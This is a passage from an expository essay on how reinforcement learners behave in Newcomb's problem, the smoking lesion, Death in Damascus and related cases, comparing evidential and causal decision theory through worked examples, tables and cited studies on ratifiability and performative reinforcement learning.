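2. When a new problem arrives, find its group and average the rewards that followed each act.
3. Take the act with the highest average, except on occasional rounds of exploration, when the agent tries an act that does not currently look best.

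Let x be the kind of situation the agent observes. If it has taken act a in that situation n times and received rewards r₁ to rₙ, its average for a is

Q(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Suppose that whenever the agent takes a in situation x, each outcome o has the same probability P(o | a, x), regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. By the law of large numbers, the share of those rounds that end in o approaches P(o | a, x) as n grows. Each of them adds U(o) to the sum, so

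Q(a) → Σ P(o | a, x) · U(o)

The right-hand side is the EDT formula. If one act has the highest value under that formula, it will also have the highest average once the agent has tried every act often enough. The agent will then take that act in every round except when exploring. It therefore matches an EDT agent whose credences equal the true frequencies. Oesterheld calls the result "trivial to prove".

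Suppose a learner has played 400 rounds of Newcomb's problem against a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing in 200 rounds and two-boxing in the other 200. Typically, it will have found the million in 198 of its one-boxing rounds, for an average of $990,000. In its two-boxing rounds, it will have received $1,001,000 twice and $1,000 198 times, for an average of $11,000. Because it repeats what has paid more, it will one-box from then on, even if it does not know that there is a predictor.

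Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) simulated learners of this type in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. They used reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. In their scenario, a deep-sea robot and a human in a submarine find two leaking oil wells and cannot communicate. The robot loses 2,000 units if both make repairs, 3,000 if neither does, 4,000 if only the robot does, and 1,000 if only the human does. Not making repairs therefore saves the robot 1,000 units whatever the human does. But if the human's choice matches the robot's with a probability above 0.75, making repairs has the higher expected utility under EDT.

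One simulated robot averaged its past payoffs, and another used a standard learning rule called SARSA. Each played 10,000 rounds and explored 10% of the time. Both learned to repair when the probability of a match was high and to refuse when it was low. When the probability was near 0.75, where the two acts are about equally good, the SARSA robot chose roughly at random.

### Evolution in place of learning

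Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, reach a similar result for a population whose members need not learn. Their model randomly matches predictors with two types of "predictees". Those who follow the Backtracking Principle take their own predictability into account when calculating expected utilities, and choose one box. Those who follow the Disconnection Principle ignore their predictability and choose both. The predictors can observe a predictee's type and so foresee the choice. In this model, evolution favours the backtrackers.

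This could happen within two generations. Suppose that the predictors never make mistakes, that predictees leave offspring in proportion to their winnings, and that one predictee in a thousand is a backtracker. The backtracker wins $1,000,000, and the other 999 win $999,000 between them. About half of the next generation are backtrackers, as are about 99.9% of the generation after that.

Albert and Heiner add a causal analysis to show that their result does not depend on unusual assumptions about causation. A predictee's type influences the prediction, so a believer in CDT can agree that being a backtracker is beneficial, just as she can agree that taking Nozick's EDT pill would be beneficial in a world full of Newcomb's problems. She can't explain the learner's success this way, because the law of effect reinforces single acts rather than the whole types that evolution selects, and a single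 act comes too late to influence the prediction.

### When the learner can see the million

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the learner sees the contents of both boxes before choosing, so it sorts its rounds by what it saw. Whether the second box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, taking both boxes always pays exactly $1,000 more than leaving the $1,000, so the learner quickly settles on two-boxing. The predictor then nearly always leaves the second box empty, and the learner's winnings fall to about $11,000 a round. Its records give it no reason to stop, because taking both boxes still pays $1,000 more on the rare occasions when it finds the million.

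EDT gives the same advice, although *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) contains a formal model in which EDT recommends one-boxing even here. A learner could also arrive at one-boxing if it ignored what it saw and grouped all its rounds together. It would then compare an average of $990,000 in rounds where it left the $1,000 with an average of $11,000 in rounds where it took the $1,000.

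### What the proof needs

How the learner sorts its rounds also matters in the ordinary version. Suppose half of its rounds have no predictor, and in those rounds a coin toss decides whether the opaque box is full. If the learner puts all its rounds in one group, one-boxing averages $745,000 and two-boxing averages $256,000. It will one-box every time, although it could gain an extra $1,000 in each round without a predictor by taking both boxes.

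The learner also has to keep trying both acts. The first time it takes one box, there is a 1% chance that the box is empty. If that happens, its average for one-boxing is zero, and two-boxing always pays at least $1,000, so a learner that never explored would take both boxes forever. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, say that a learner explores infinitely often if it takes every act in every situation infinitely many times. Such a learner can explore more and more rarely, as long as it never stops for good.

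Conditions must also stay the same from round toround. If a predictor expects the agent to repeat its last act, the payoff from an act depends on what the agent did in the previous round, so the average payoffs change with the agent's habits. Even a CDT agent then has a reason to take one box in this round if it cares about its winnings in the next.

Finally, the rewards have to come from what actually happened. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers agents rewarded by an overseer, such as a human supervisor. If the overseer counts the money, the proof applies. But the overseer may see only the act and have to estimate how much money it brought. If the overseer makes that estimate as CDT does, and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, they would reward taking one box with $500,000 and taking both with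 $501,000. A learner that averaged these rewards would take both boxes.

### Trials that the predictor cannot foresee

The 99% accurate predictor foresees exploratory acts as well as habitual ones. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy and can anticipate any method the agent has of randomising. Such a problem is ordinary for reinforcement learning, because the probability of each reward depends only on the act.

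If the learner instead chooses each act by tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor cannot foresee, the predictor does no better than guessing. As in a randomised trial, one-boxing then averages $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. But because the reward can vary by a million dollars from round to round, the learner would need roughly two million trials of each act to reliably detect a difference of $1,000. When the predictor foresees the trials, a few dozen are usually enough to show that one-boxing pays more.

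An agent that randomises could record either the rewards that follow each act or the rewards that follow each probability it chooses. Oesterheld discusses this complication in the post *The law of effect, randomization and Newcomb’s problem* (2018). Bell and colleagues point out that the usual proofs, including those of Oesterheld and of Albert and Heiner, assign values to whatever the agent chooses.

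Suppose that the agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing, and that the predictor, who can foresee p but not the act, fills the opaque box with the same probability. The agent's average reward is then

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

This is highest when p is 1, so a learner that scores probabilities will come to one-box every time, as the proof implies. A learner that scores acts can go wrong when predictors respond to probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements a predictor that reads the agent's probability of one-boxing, but the agent knows the payoffs from the start and has nothing to learn.

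### Learning in the smoking lesion

Most people agree with CDT that one should smoke in the smoking lesion problem, so a learner that came to abstain would seem to have learned the wrong thing. Whether a learner comes to abstain depends on how it chooses its trials.

A single person could not learn from her own record to abstain from smoking. She either always has the lesion or never has it, so comparing the days she smokes with the days she abstains would show only that smoking is pleasant. The correlation can appear if we replace the lesion with a hidden condition that is present on half of all days. The condition causes a migraine on 90% of the days when it is present, and other things cause one on 10% of the days when it is absent. Smoking adds 1 to her utility, a migraine subtracts 10, and smoking has no effect on migraines.

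The condition also causes an urge to smoke. For 800 days the learner does whatever it feels like, and it smokes on 350 of the 400 days with the condition and on 50 of the 400 days without it. It gets a migraine on 320 of its 400 smoking days (315 with the condition and 5 without it), but on only 80 of its 400 abstaining days. The table compares this with 800 days on which the learner tosses a coin to decide whether to smoke.

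| How the learner chooses | Migraines on smoking days | Migraines on abstaining days | Average after smoking | Average after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By following the urge | 320 of 400 | 80 of 400 | −7 | −2 |
| By tossing a coin | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 | −4 | −5 |

The migraine rates in the top row, 80% and 20%, match the credences in cancer in Schwarz's version of the problem. A learner with this record will abstain, but one that chose by tossing a coin will smoke, because the coin toss broke the connection between the condition and smoking.

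The first learner's record will change once it acts on what it has learned. When it abstains as a rule, it gets a migraine on about half of the days it abstains, and its average after abstaining falls towards −5. If it still smokes occasionally, on days chosen by a coin flip, its average after smoking rises from −7 towards −4, and after enough of these days it will take up smoking again.

But if the agent smokes only when it can't resist the urge, and seven in eight of these lapses come on days when it has the condition, its average payoff after smoking stays at −7. So it will keep abstaining and get about −5 a day, although it could have got −4 a day by smoking every day.

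The proof holds for both kinds of exploration, since the averages approach the values in the EDT formula. But those values depend on what makes the learner smoke. EDT and CDT agree if a coin flip determines whether the learner smokes, because smoking is then not a sign of the condition, and they disagree if the urge determines it, because smoking is then a sign of the condition.

*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, an online defence of EDT, argues that few people would call it irrational to have quit smoking because of its correlation with cancer before anyone had run randomised trials. This is a good defence of a learner that has no idea what causes its migraines, but a weaker defence of one that knows smoking is harmless and abstains anyway.

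The learner could also follow the tickle defence and record each day whether it feels the urge. Suppose it felt the urge on exactly the 400 days when it smoked. On days with the urge, it has an 80% chance of a migraine whether or not it smokes, so smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −8. On days without the urge, the chance is 20%, so smoking is worth −1 and abstaining −2. Smoking is better by 1 on both kinds of day.

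The learner could not have discovered this in the first 800 days, because it smoked exactly when it had the urge. To make the comparison, it has to sometimes resist the urge and sometimes smoke without it, for reasons that are not themselves signs of the condition.

### Removing the correlation by reflection

An agent facing Newcomb's problem may not feel any urge it could write down. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always knows its own beliefs and desires, and that this knowledge is just as useful. He assumed that whatever makes a rational agent's choice predictable must work through those beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows them, its act gives it no further evidence about the opaque box, so under EDT it should take both boxes. Eells called this self-knowledge a "metatickle". Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, tries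 to show how an agent could acquire it by deliberating.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms had found an obstacle using a model in which a deliberating agent gradually becomes more confident that it will perform whichever act currently looks better under EDT. With the usual prizes, one-boxing looks better as long as the probability of the million is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. In keeping with Eells's idea, Skyrms assumed that this difference shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of what it will do.

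An agent that starts out undecided has a large gap, so it leans towards one-boxing. As it becomes nearly certain of one-boxing, the gap falls to 0.001 and the two acts look equally good. If it became any more certain, the gap would shrink further and two-boxing would look better, which would push it back. The agent therefore stays almost certain of one-boxing. Only an agent that started out close to certain of two-boxing becomes fully certain of it.

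Huttegger objects that the stuck agent has no good reason to stop thinking. Its act is still correlated with the contents of the box, so it may have more to learn about itself. In his model, the gap keeps shrinking for as long as the agent deliberates, however sure it is about what it will do. The agent may lean towards one-boxing at first, but the gap eventually falls below 0.001, and from then on two-boxing looks better. The agent becomes certain that it will take both boxes, and EDT and CDT agree.

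Huttegger does not think reflection always has this effect. The predictor may know something about how the agent makes decisions that the agent cannot discover by introspection. Such an agent believes that something besides its credences, utilities and decision rule influences its choice, so it does not regard itself as acting with what Huttegger calls integrity. If the gap remains large enough, it may take one box.

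David Lewis argued against Eells that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational, including those who cannot tell how strong their desires are until they act. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories, and that partly rational people may find CDT hard to apply too. This reply is reasonable if the aim is to compare the theories' best versions. But a learner that only averages its rewards does not examine its reasons, so Huttegger's result does not imply that it will stop one-boxing.

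A more reflective learner could use its results to check whether Huttegger's condition holds. It could record its beliefs and inclinations at the end of each deliberation and group its rounds by these notes. If, within a group, it still finds the million much more often after one-boxing than after two-boxing, the predictor must be using something the notes leave out, and one-boxing will have the higher average. If the difference disappears, two-boxing will average $1,000 more. As with the urge to smoke, the learner can make this comparison only if it sometimes performs each act in the same frame of mind, so an agent whose reasons fully determined its acts could not make it.

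### Whether the procedure assumes its conclusion

A defender of CDT can object that the procedure presupposes EDT. Averaging the rewards that followed an act is a way of estimating the value in the EDT formula, which is why the proof is so short. If the proof is meant to show that EDT is correct, it therefore faces the same charge of circularity as the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument.

Oesterheld offers the proof for other purposes. It helps people understand EDT, since they often find it surprising that the theory amounts to doing what has worked well in the past. It also helps explain how the simple decision-making policies used in AI behave in Newcomb-like problems, and how a programmer could implement a particular decision theory. These purposes require only that some agents evaluate acts by averaging rewards, not that this is the right way to evaluate them.

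This answers the objection, but it also limits how much the proof can help an agent that is unsure which theory is correct. An agent with 0.6 credence in CDT can accept every step of the proof and keep that credence. It has learned only how it would come to behave if it chose according to the law of effect.

It might have other reasons not to do that. Aryal and colleagues object that an EDT agent takes one box without accurately modelling the causal structure of the problem, and can go wrong in similar situations. The averaging learner has no causal model either. It records only acts and rewards, whether it is playing against a predictor or giving in to an urge to smoke. To take one box but also smoke, as FDT recommends, an agent would need to know where each correlation comes from, and the averages do not contain that information.

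## The view that learners settle only where no other act looks better

The averaging learner comes to one-box because its predictor foresees every act, including those it performs only as experiments. A predictor might instead know only how likely the learner is to perform each act. Bell and colleagues study this case and find that if the learner's behaviour in Newcomb's problem settles down while it keeps exploring, it settles on taking both boxes.

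The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, and other drivers cannot tell which. Careful days probably bring fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so careful driving looks best. But if thousands of these cars always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they give way and start cutting them off, as people have reportedly done to real self-driving cars. This random trial correctly compared the two styles for a car with no reputation, but it could not show how well careful driving works once everyone expects it.

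### A decision process that responds to the policy

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next situation depend only on the present situation and the act. Bell and colleagues define a more general Newcomb-like decision process with five parts:

- S, a finite set of situations, known as states
- A, a finite set of acts
- T, which determines the next state, possibly at random
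- R, which determines the reward, possibly at random
- γ, a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less

T and R now depend on the agent's policy π as well as on the state and the act. The policy gives the probability π(a | s) of each act a in each state s, so a reward can depend on how likely the agent was to take an act it did not take.

The learners in the study keep a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each act in each state. This number estimates the total discounted reward if the agent performs a in s and then follows its policy. Suppose it performs a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The standard method known as Q-learning then revises the entry:

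Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum is over the acts a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α controls how far the entry moves. In a problem with one state and no discounted future value, the entry moves toward r alone. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 10 moves an entry from 8 to 8.2. If α is 1/n on the nth trial of an act, the entry is the average of that act's rewards.

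The learner can turn its table into a policy in two common ways. An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest entry with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise tries another act. A softmax learner gives each act a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. If two acts have entries of 5 and 10, it takes the second 73% of the time at a temperature of 5 and 99.3% at a temperature of 1. Either learner can explore less over time by lowering ε or τ towards zero.

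### Newcomb's problem with a predictor of probabilities

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. Let p be the agent's probability of one-boxing. The predictor knows p but cannot foresee the act, and fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then yields 10p on average and two-boxing yields 5 + 10p. The policy as a whole earns

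p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing yields | Two-boxing yields | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to one-box every time. But the learner's table compares the two acts under its current policy, and two-boxing always looks better by 5. If the learner nearly always one-boxes, its rare experiments with two-boxing earn 15, so it starts to two-box more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and both acts earn less, but the gap stays at 5. The learner can therefore settle only at p = 0, where it earns 5 and its occasional experiments with one-boxing earn nothing.

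A CDT agent would rank the acts the same way, since it holds the prediction fixed when it compares them. The learner has no concept of causation, but it compares acts while its policy, and therefore the predictor's behaviour, stays the same.

### Ratifiable policies

Philosophers call a decision ratifiable if the acts it selects still look best to an agent that has made it. Bell and colleagues make this precise by defining a policy as strongly ratifiable if every act it ever selects has the highest expected reward of all available acts, given that the agent is following that policy.

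Their central theorem is that a learner's policy can converge only to a strongly ratifiable one, at least in the states it visits infinitely often. The theorem has two conditions. In the long run, the learner must almost always take acts whose estimated value is at or close to the maximum. And if its policy converges, its estimates must converge to the true expected rewards under that policy. Q-learning meets the second condition in problems that vary continuously with the policy, as long as the learner explores infinitely often and uses suitable learning rates.

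Suppose the learner had settled on a policy that sometimes selects an act worse than some alternative. Its entries would eventually reflect the difference and it would move towards the better act, so it would not have settled.

Death in Damascus, a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976, shows that a ratifiable policy may have to be random. Death has already decided whether to wait for the agent tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and dies if it picks the same city. In the formal version, surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and Death picks each city with the probability that the agent's policy assigns to that city.

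If the agent stays with probability d, staying is worth 10 × (1 − d) and fleeing is worth 10d. An agent that is more likely to stay would do better to flee, and vice versa, so only d = 1/2 is ratifiable. It is also the best policy, earning 5, whereas always choosing the same city earns nothing.

Other problems have several ratifiable policies, and the learner may settle on a poor one. In the Coordination Game, two players choose a or b. Each receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Suppose the learner's opponent draws its act from the same policy as the learner. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. A learner that has settled on b earns 1 per round. When it experiments with a, its opponent is still choosing b, so a seems worthless, although a policy of always choosing a would earn 2 per round.

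In symmetric games of this sort, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it, meaning that neither could gain by changing only her own strategy. Economists have long known that some simple learning methods can settle only on Nash equilibria and sometimes never settle at all.

Every problem has a ratifiable policy if its rewards and transitions vary continuously with the agent's probabilities of choosing each act. Many real predictors should meet this condition, because a predictor that estimates these probabilities from samples of behaviour will respond only slightly to a slight change in them. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death always goes to the city the agent is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if both are equally likely. Whatever the agent's policy, it would then do better to go to the other city.

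A learner that stops exploring may never discover that an untried act would be better. Its final policy then need only be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the acts it still takes are equally good. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, so a learner that stops exploring early could keep one-boxing forever.

Some excellent policies fail even the weak test. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the agent takes the first of two acts with probability p. The second act pays −100 × (p − 1/2)², and the first pays 1 more. The best policy is p = 0.505, which pays about 0.5 on average. But the first act always looks better by 1, so a learner that keeps exploring can settle only at p = 1, where its average payoff is −24.

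### Learners that never settle

The theorem limits which policies a learner can settle on, but does not guarantee that it will settle. An ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring, but less and less often, can never settle in Death in Damascus, because it always strongly favours one city and the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. Death is usually waiting in the favoured city, so the learner's estimated value for that city falls until the other looks better. The learner may visit each city about equally often over many days, but Death responds to its current policy, so with ε at 1% the learner averages only 0.2 a day, compared with 5 for choosing evenly at random each day.

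A softmax learner can mix more evenly. Bell and colleagues simulated one in an asymmetric version of the problem, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy is to flee to Aleppo with probability 2/3, which is also the best policy, earning about 6.67. The temperature in round n was n^(−α), so a larger α (here not the learning rate) meant faster cooling. A run counted as a success if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. A learner that always fled would value it at only 5.

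They ran 20,000 simulations for each α on a coarse grid, and 510,000 for each on a finer grid between 0.5 and 0.55. The learner converged reliably if it cooled slowly enough, and the graph of its success rate has a distinct kink at α = 0.5. Fast cooling is risky because the learner becomes almost certain to choose an act that is only slightly ahead in the table. After 5,000 rounds with α = 0.3, an act whose entry is 0.1 higher is about 3.6 times as likely to be chosen as the other. With α = 0.5, it is nearly 1,200 times as likely, so the learner has little chance to correct a mistaken entry.

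Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show this. It has three acts arranged in a cycle. Each act's expected reward is the probability of the next act in the cycle, plus a bonus that is proportional to the act's own probability and disappears if any act has a probability below 1/4. Mixing the three evenly is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, earning about 2.03. But if the probabilities drift to 35%, 33% and 32%, the acts yield about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The most likely act now looks best, so the learner moves further from the even mixture. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner that keeps exploring as it cools will almost surely never converge here.

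They suspect the same thing happens in a more natural game, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, but have not proved it. The opponent chooses each act with the same probability as the learner. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five simulated runs, a softmax learner showed no sign of converging. In five more, an ε-greedy learner with ε at 1% kept switching its favourite act. Each cycle took longer than the last, so even the overall share of rounds in which it played rock did not appear to converge.

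In this game, a learner does better by not settling. The only ratifiable policy is to mix the three acts evenly, which averages −3, the lowest of any policy. Always playing rock would produce only draws, but it is not ratifiable, because paper would then look like a certain win. The ε-greedy learner, which never settles, nearly always draws and averages about −0.09.

### When an unsettled learner one-boxes

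An ε-greedy learner can also do well in Newcomb's problem by not settling. Take one that explores 10% of the time and averages all its past rewards for each act. In rounds when it favours one-boxing, p is 0.9, so one-boxing yields 9 and two-boxing 14. When it favours two-boxing, p is 0.1, and the acts yield 1 and 6. Two-boxing is better by 5 in both kinds of round. But the learner does most of its one-boxing in the first kind, when the opaque box is usually full, so its combined averages can favour one-boxing:

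| Share of rounds in which it favoured one-boxing | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 8.9 | 10.0 |

At 50%, one-boxing looks better, so the learner favours it and the share rises. At 90%, two-boxing looks better, and the share falls. The share hovers around 83%, and the learner earns about 8.8 a round. With 1% exploration, the share would hover around 99%. This is consistent with the theorem, because the policy keeps jumping between two values of p and never converges.

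The outcome depends on how the learner starts. If the share begins below about 17%, the learner settles into favouring two-boxing and earns 5.5. A softmax learner that cools slowly should also end up two-boxing, because its probabilities change gradually and its averages therefore reflect roughly one policy at a time.

### Valuing acts and valuing policies

Oesterheld's proof requires that each act's chance of producing a given outcome stay the same from round to round. This is true when the predictor foresees the act itself, and it was true for the simulated robots of Meyer and colleagues.

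When the predictor knows only p, each act's payoff changes as the learner changes. The proof applies again if the learner assigns values to policies instead of acts. For example, if it tries p = 0.2 and p = 0.8 for many rounds each, it records average payoffs of 6 and 9, so it moves towards one-boxing.

| | The learner values acts | The learner values policies |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor foresees the act | One-boxes | One-boxes |
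| The predictor knows only the probabilities | Two-boxes, if it settles | One-boxes |

The two-boxing learner's behavior is consistent with EDT. If an agent already knows p, and the predictor knows nothing more, EDT recommends two-boxing, for the reason Eells gave. If the agent is still choosing p, a high p is strong evidence that the box contains the money. Whether EDT recommends one-boxing therefore depends on whether the agent is choosing an act or a policy.

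A predictor's overall accuracy does not show which case a learner is in. Suppose an ε-greedy learner one-boxes in 99% of rounds. A predictor who always predicts one-boxing is then right 99% of the time, but the learner still finds the opaque box full whenever it tries two-boxing.

Bell and colleagues consider it more realistic for an AI's predictor to know the probabilities of its acts than to know the acts themselves. A computer program can choose acts with pseudo-random numbers, and someone who has read its code may know the probabilities without knowing which number comes next. This view is reasonable for outsiders who rely on published code or a reputation, such as drivers who meet a self-driving car. But someone who also has the starting value of the random-number generator can work out every act in advance, and an exact copy running on the same inputs and random numbers will do whatever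 the original does.

They also expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomb-like. What happens to a self-driving car depends mostly on what it does, and only a little on what others expect of it. A learner that values acts will often do well in such situations, and may go wrong mainly where its reputation matters.

### Learners that adjust their probabilities directly

Many modern systems, including trained language models, learn by policy-gradient methods. These adjust the probabilities of acts directly, in whichever direction promises more reward. This might seem to solve the problem, since the policy's earnings of 5 + 5p rise with p. But the standard methods estimate the direction as if the environment would not respond to the change. In the Newcomb example, the slope they follow is the yield of one-boxing minus the yield of two-boxing:

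10p − (5 + 10p) = −5

The learner therefore lowers p, although the true slope is +5. Its estimate of the slope omits the 10 that comes from p's effect on the contents of the opaque box, which both acts collect.

In *Performative Policy Gradient*, Basu, Das and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this correction. They add terms to the usual gradient to account for how a change of policy alters the rewards and the transitions between states. They compared the corrected method with two earlier ones in a simulated grid world, over 1,000 iterations and 20 random seeds. The corrected method reached an average return of about 18, while one earlier method stayed near 0 and the other made no notable progress. Their theorem assumes that the environment responds smoothly, and guarantees only that the learner gets close to the best policy. The learner also needs to know or estimate how its policy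 changes the environment, and it cannot learn this from the rewards for single acts.

The rival methods come from a line of research that began with *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022). In that paper, a policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the environment it brings about, which is essentially what Bell and colleagues call ratifiable. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most once the environment has responded to it.

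They illustrate the difference with two acts in a single state. If the agent takes act a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − kθ for a and 1/2 + kθ for b, for a small positive k. Always taking b is stable and yields 0.5 a step. With k = 0.2, taking a with probability 1/4 yields an average of 0.525, because it raises the reward for b. They prove that an agent that repeatedly retrains in the environment produced by its last policy will converge to an approximately stable policy if that environment responds mildly enough and the method penalises extreme policies strongly enough. Gradient steps lead to the same kind of policy. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) extends results of this type to several agents that learn independently.

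An agent can also find the true slope by comparing whole policies. In Newcomb's problem, it could one-box half the time and earn 7.5 a round, then one-box 60% of the time and earn 8, and conclude that the slope is 5 without knowing anything about the predictor. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) builds an algorithm on such comparisons and proves that it reaches an approximately optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps. The proof requires smooth responses, regular visits to every state, and a randomness bonus large enough to outweigh the environment's response. The comparisons can be slow because the agent must keep to each policy long enough to measure it.

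*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the assumption that the environment responds smoothly by allowing mixtures of policies. The learner draws a policy at random before each episode, and the environment responds to the one drawn. The mixture is stable if no single policy would have done better, on average, in the environments that the drawn policies produced. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, drawing "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" equally often is stable, because every round is a draw, whereas sticking to one act against the same opponents would average −3.

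Mixtures do not help in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxing would have yielded 5 more than one-boxing in every environment the learner produced, so the only stable mixture is to always two-box. In problems with more than one state, Mandal shows that a learner can always approach a weaker, local stability, but sometimes no mixture comes close to full stability.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) tested standard learners of both types in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. On a quarter of turns, the agent sees a button and gains 1 for pushing it or loses 1 for not pushing it. On the other turns there is no button, and the environment simulates the agent to find out whether it would push one. The agent loses 1 if it would and gains 1 if it would not. Never pushing averages +0.5 a turn, and always pushing averages −0.5.

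After 100,000 steps, all four learners had negative averages:

| Learner | What it adjusts | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Values of acts, in a table | −0.449 |
| DQN | Values of acts, in a neural network | −0.467 |
| A2C | Probabilities of acts | −0.498 |
| PPO | Probabilities of acts | −0.242 |

PPO's score was the best, but an agent that pushed the button 74% of the time would do equally well. Whenever there is a button, pushing it earns 2 more than not pushing it. The penalty comes on other turns, regardless of what the agent does on those turns, so nothing in the rewards connects the penalty with pushing.

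### Learners that model the predictor or themselves

An agent with a model of the predictor can calculate what each policy would earn before trying it. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that picks, from a set of candidate policies, the one with the highest worst-case expected reward. In their Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. Against a predictor of accuracy c, always one-boxing earns 10c on average and always two-boxing earns 11 − 10c, so one-boxing is better when c is above 0.55. The agent switched policies at that accuracy. They report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, its asymmetric version and the Coordination Game. But this agent starts out knowing the payoffs and how the predictor responds to its policy.

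In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that start out uncertain about both their own acts and their observations, and use Bayes' rule to learn to predict them. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about others who reason similarly, as EDT recommends, so it can cooperate with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. The proof requires each agent to begin with some credence in the true description of the whole world, including the agent itself.

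An agent's uncertainty about its own p can lead it to one-box even when the predictor knows only p. Suppose the agent thinks p is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. One-boxing would be evidence for 0.9, so the agent expects 8.2 from one-boxing and 6.8 from two-boxing, the same figures as in the middle row of the ε-greedy learner's table. If it later becomes certain that p is 0.9, it will expect 9 from one-boxing and 14 from two-boxing. An agent facing an exact twin would still have its reason to cooperate after learning its own probability, because the twin's act matches its own even when both know their probabilities.

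## The view that the decision rule cannot be separated from learning about the world

The dispute between CDT and EDT starts from an agent that already has a model of its situation. The player knows how accurate the predictor is and when the predictor filled the boxes, and the theories disagree only about what to do with this knowledge. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, thinks it is a mistake to start there.

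In comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019), she argued that learning a model and choosing with it are inseparable problems. In her view, a model has meaning only together with a method for learning models of that type. Supporters of a theory in which the agent consults a causal graph must also explain how an agent that sees only its own acts and their results could learn the graph.

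Kosoy asks how the player in Newcomb's problem came to trust the predictor. A realistic agent would have to learn to trust it, normally over many rounds. She claims that any reinforcement learner will come to one-box in repeated rounds, because one-boxing brings the money. The learner resembles a CDT agent, since its model has causal links from its acts to its next observations, but no causes of the acts. However, these links do not represent physical causes. The learner has found a million dollars whenever it took one box, so in its model, taking one box makes the money appear.

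Lukas Finnveden replied that such a learner follows EDT, as Oesterheld's proof implies. The learner can be described as following either CDT or EDT, because a CDT agent that believes its act fills the box makes the same choice as an EDT agent that treats its act as a sign of a full box. This supports Kosoy's suspicion that asking which theory to apply to a given model is the wrong question.

However, her claim about "any" reinforcement learner is too broad. Bell and colleagues showed that a learner that values acts can settle only on two-boxing if the predictor knows only the probabilities with which it chooses each act. Kosoy acknowledged that this version is harder, because an agent would struggle to discover from experience that the predictor responds to those probabilities.

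Another commenter objected that people can use a model that separates learning from choosing without believing that the two are separate. Calculus, for example, gives the volume of a sphere whether or not space is infinitely divisible. This is a fair defence of CDT and EDT as tools for an agent that already has a good model of the world, but it leaves open how an agent without one could get one.

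### What each theory needs from data

MacDermott and colleagues compare decision theories by the models they require, using Pearl's ladder of causal models. A model on the lowest rung describes which things tend to occur together. A model on the next rung also describes what would happen if someone intervened.

| Theory | What the agent must estimate | What could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Expected utility given the act and the observations | Records of similar agents facing the same problem |
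| CDT | Expected utility if someone sets the act, given the observations | A trial in which an outsider assigns acts unforeseeably |
| Updateless EDT | Expected utility given the whole decision rule | Records that include each agent's decision rule |
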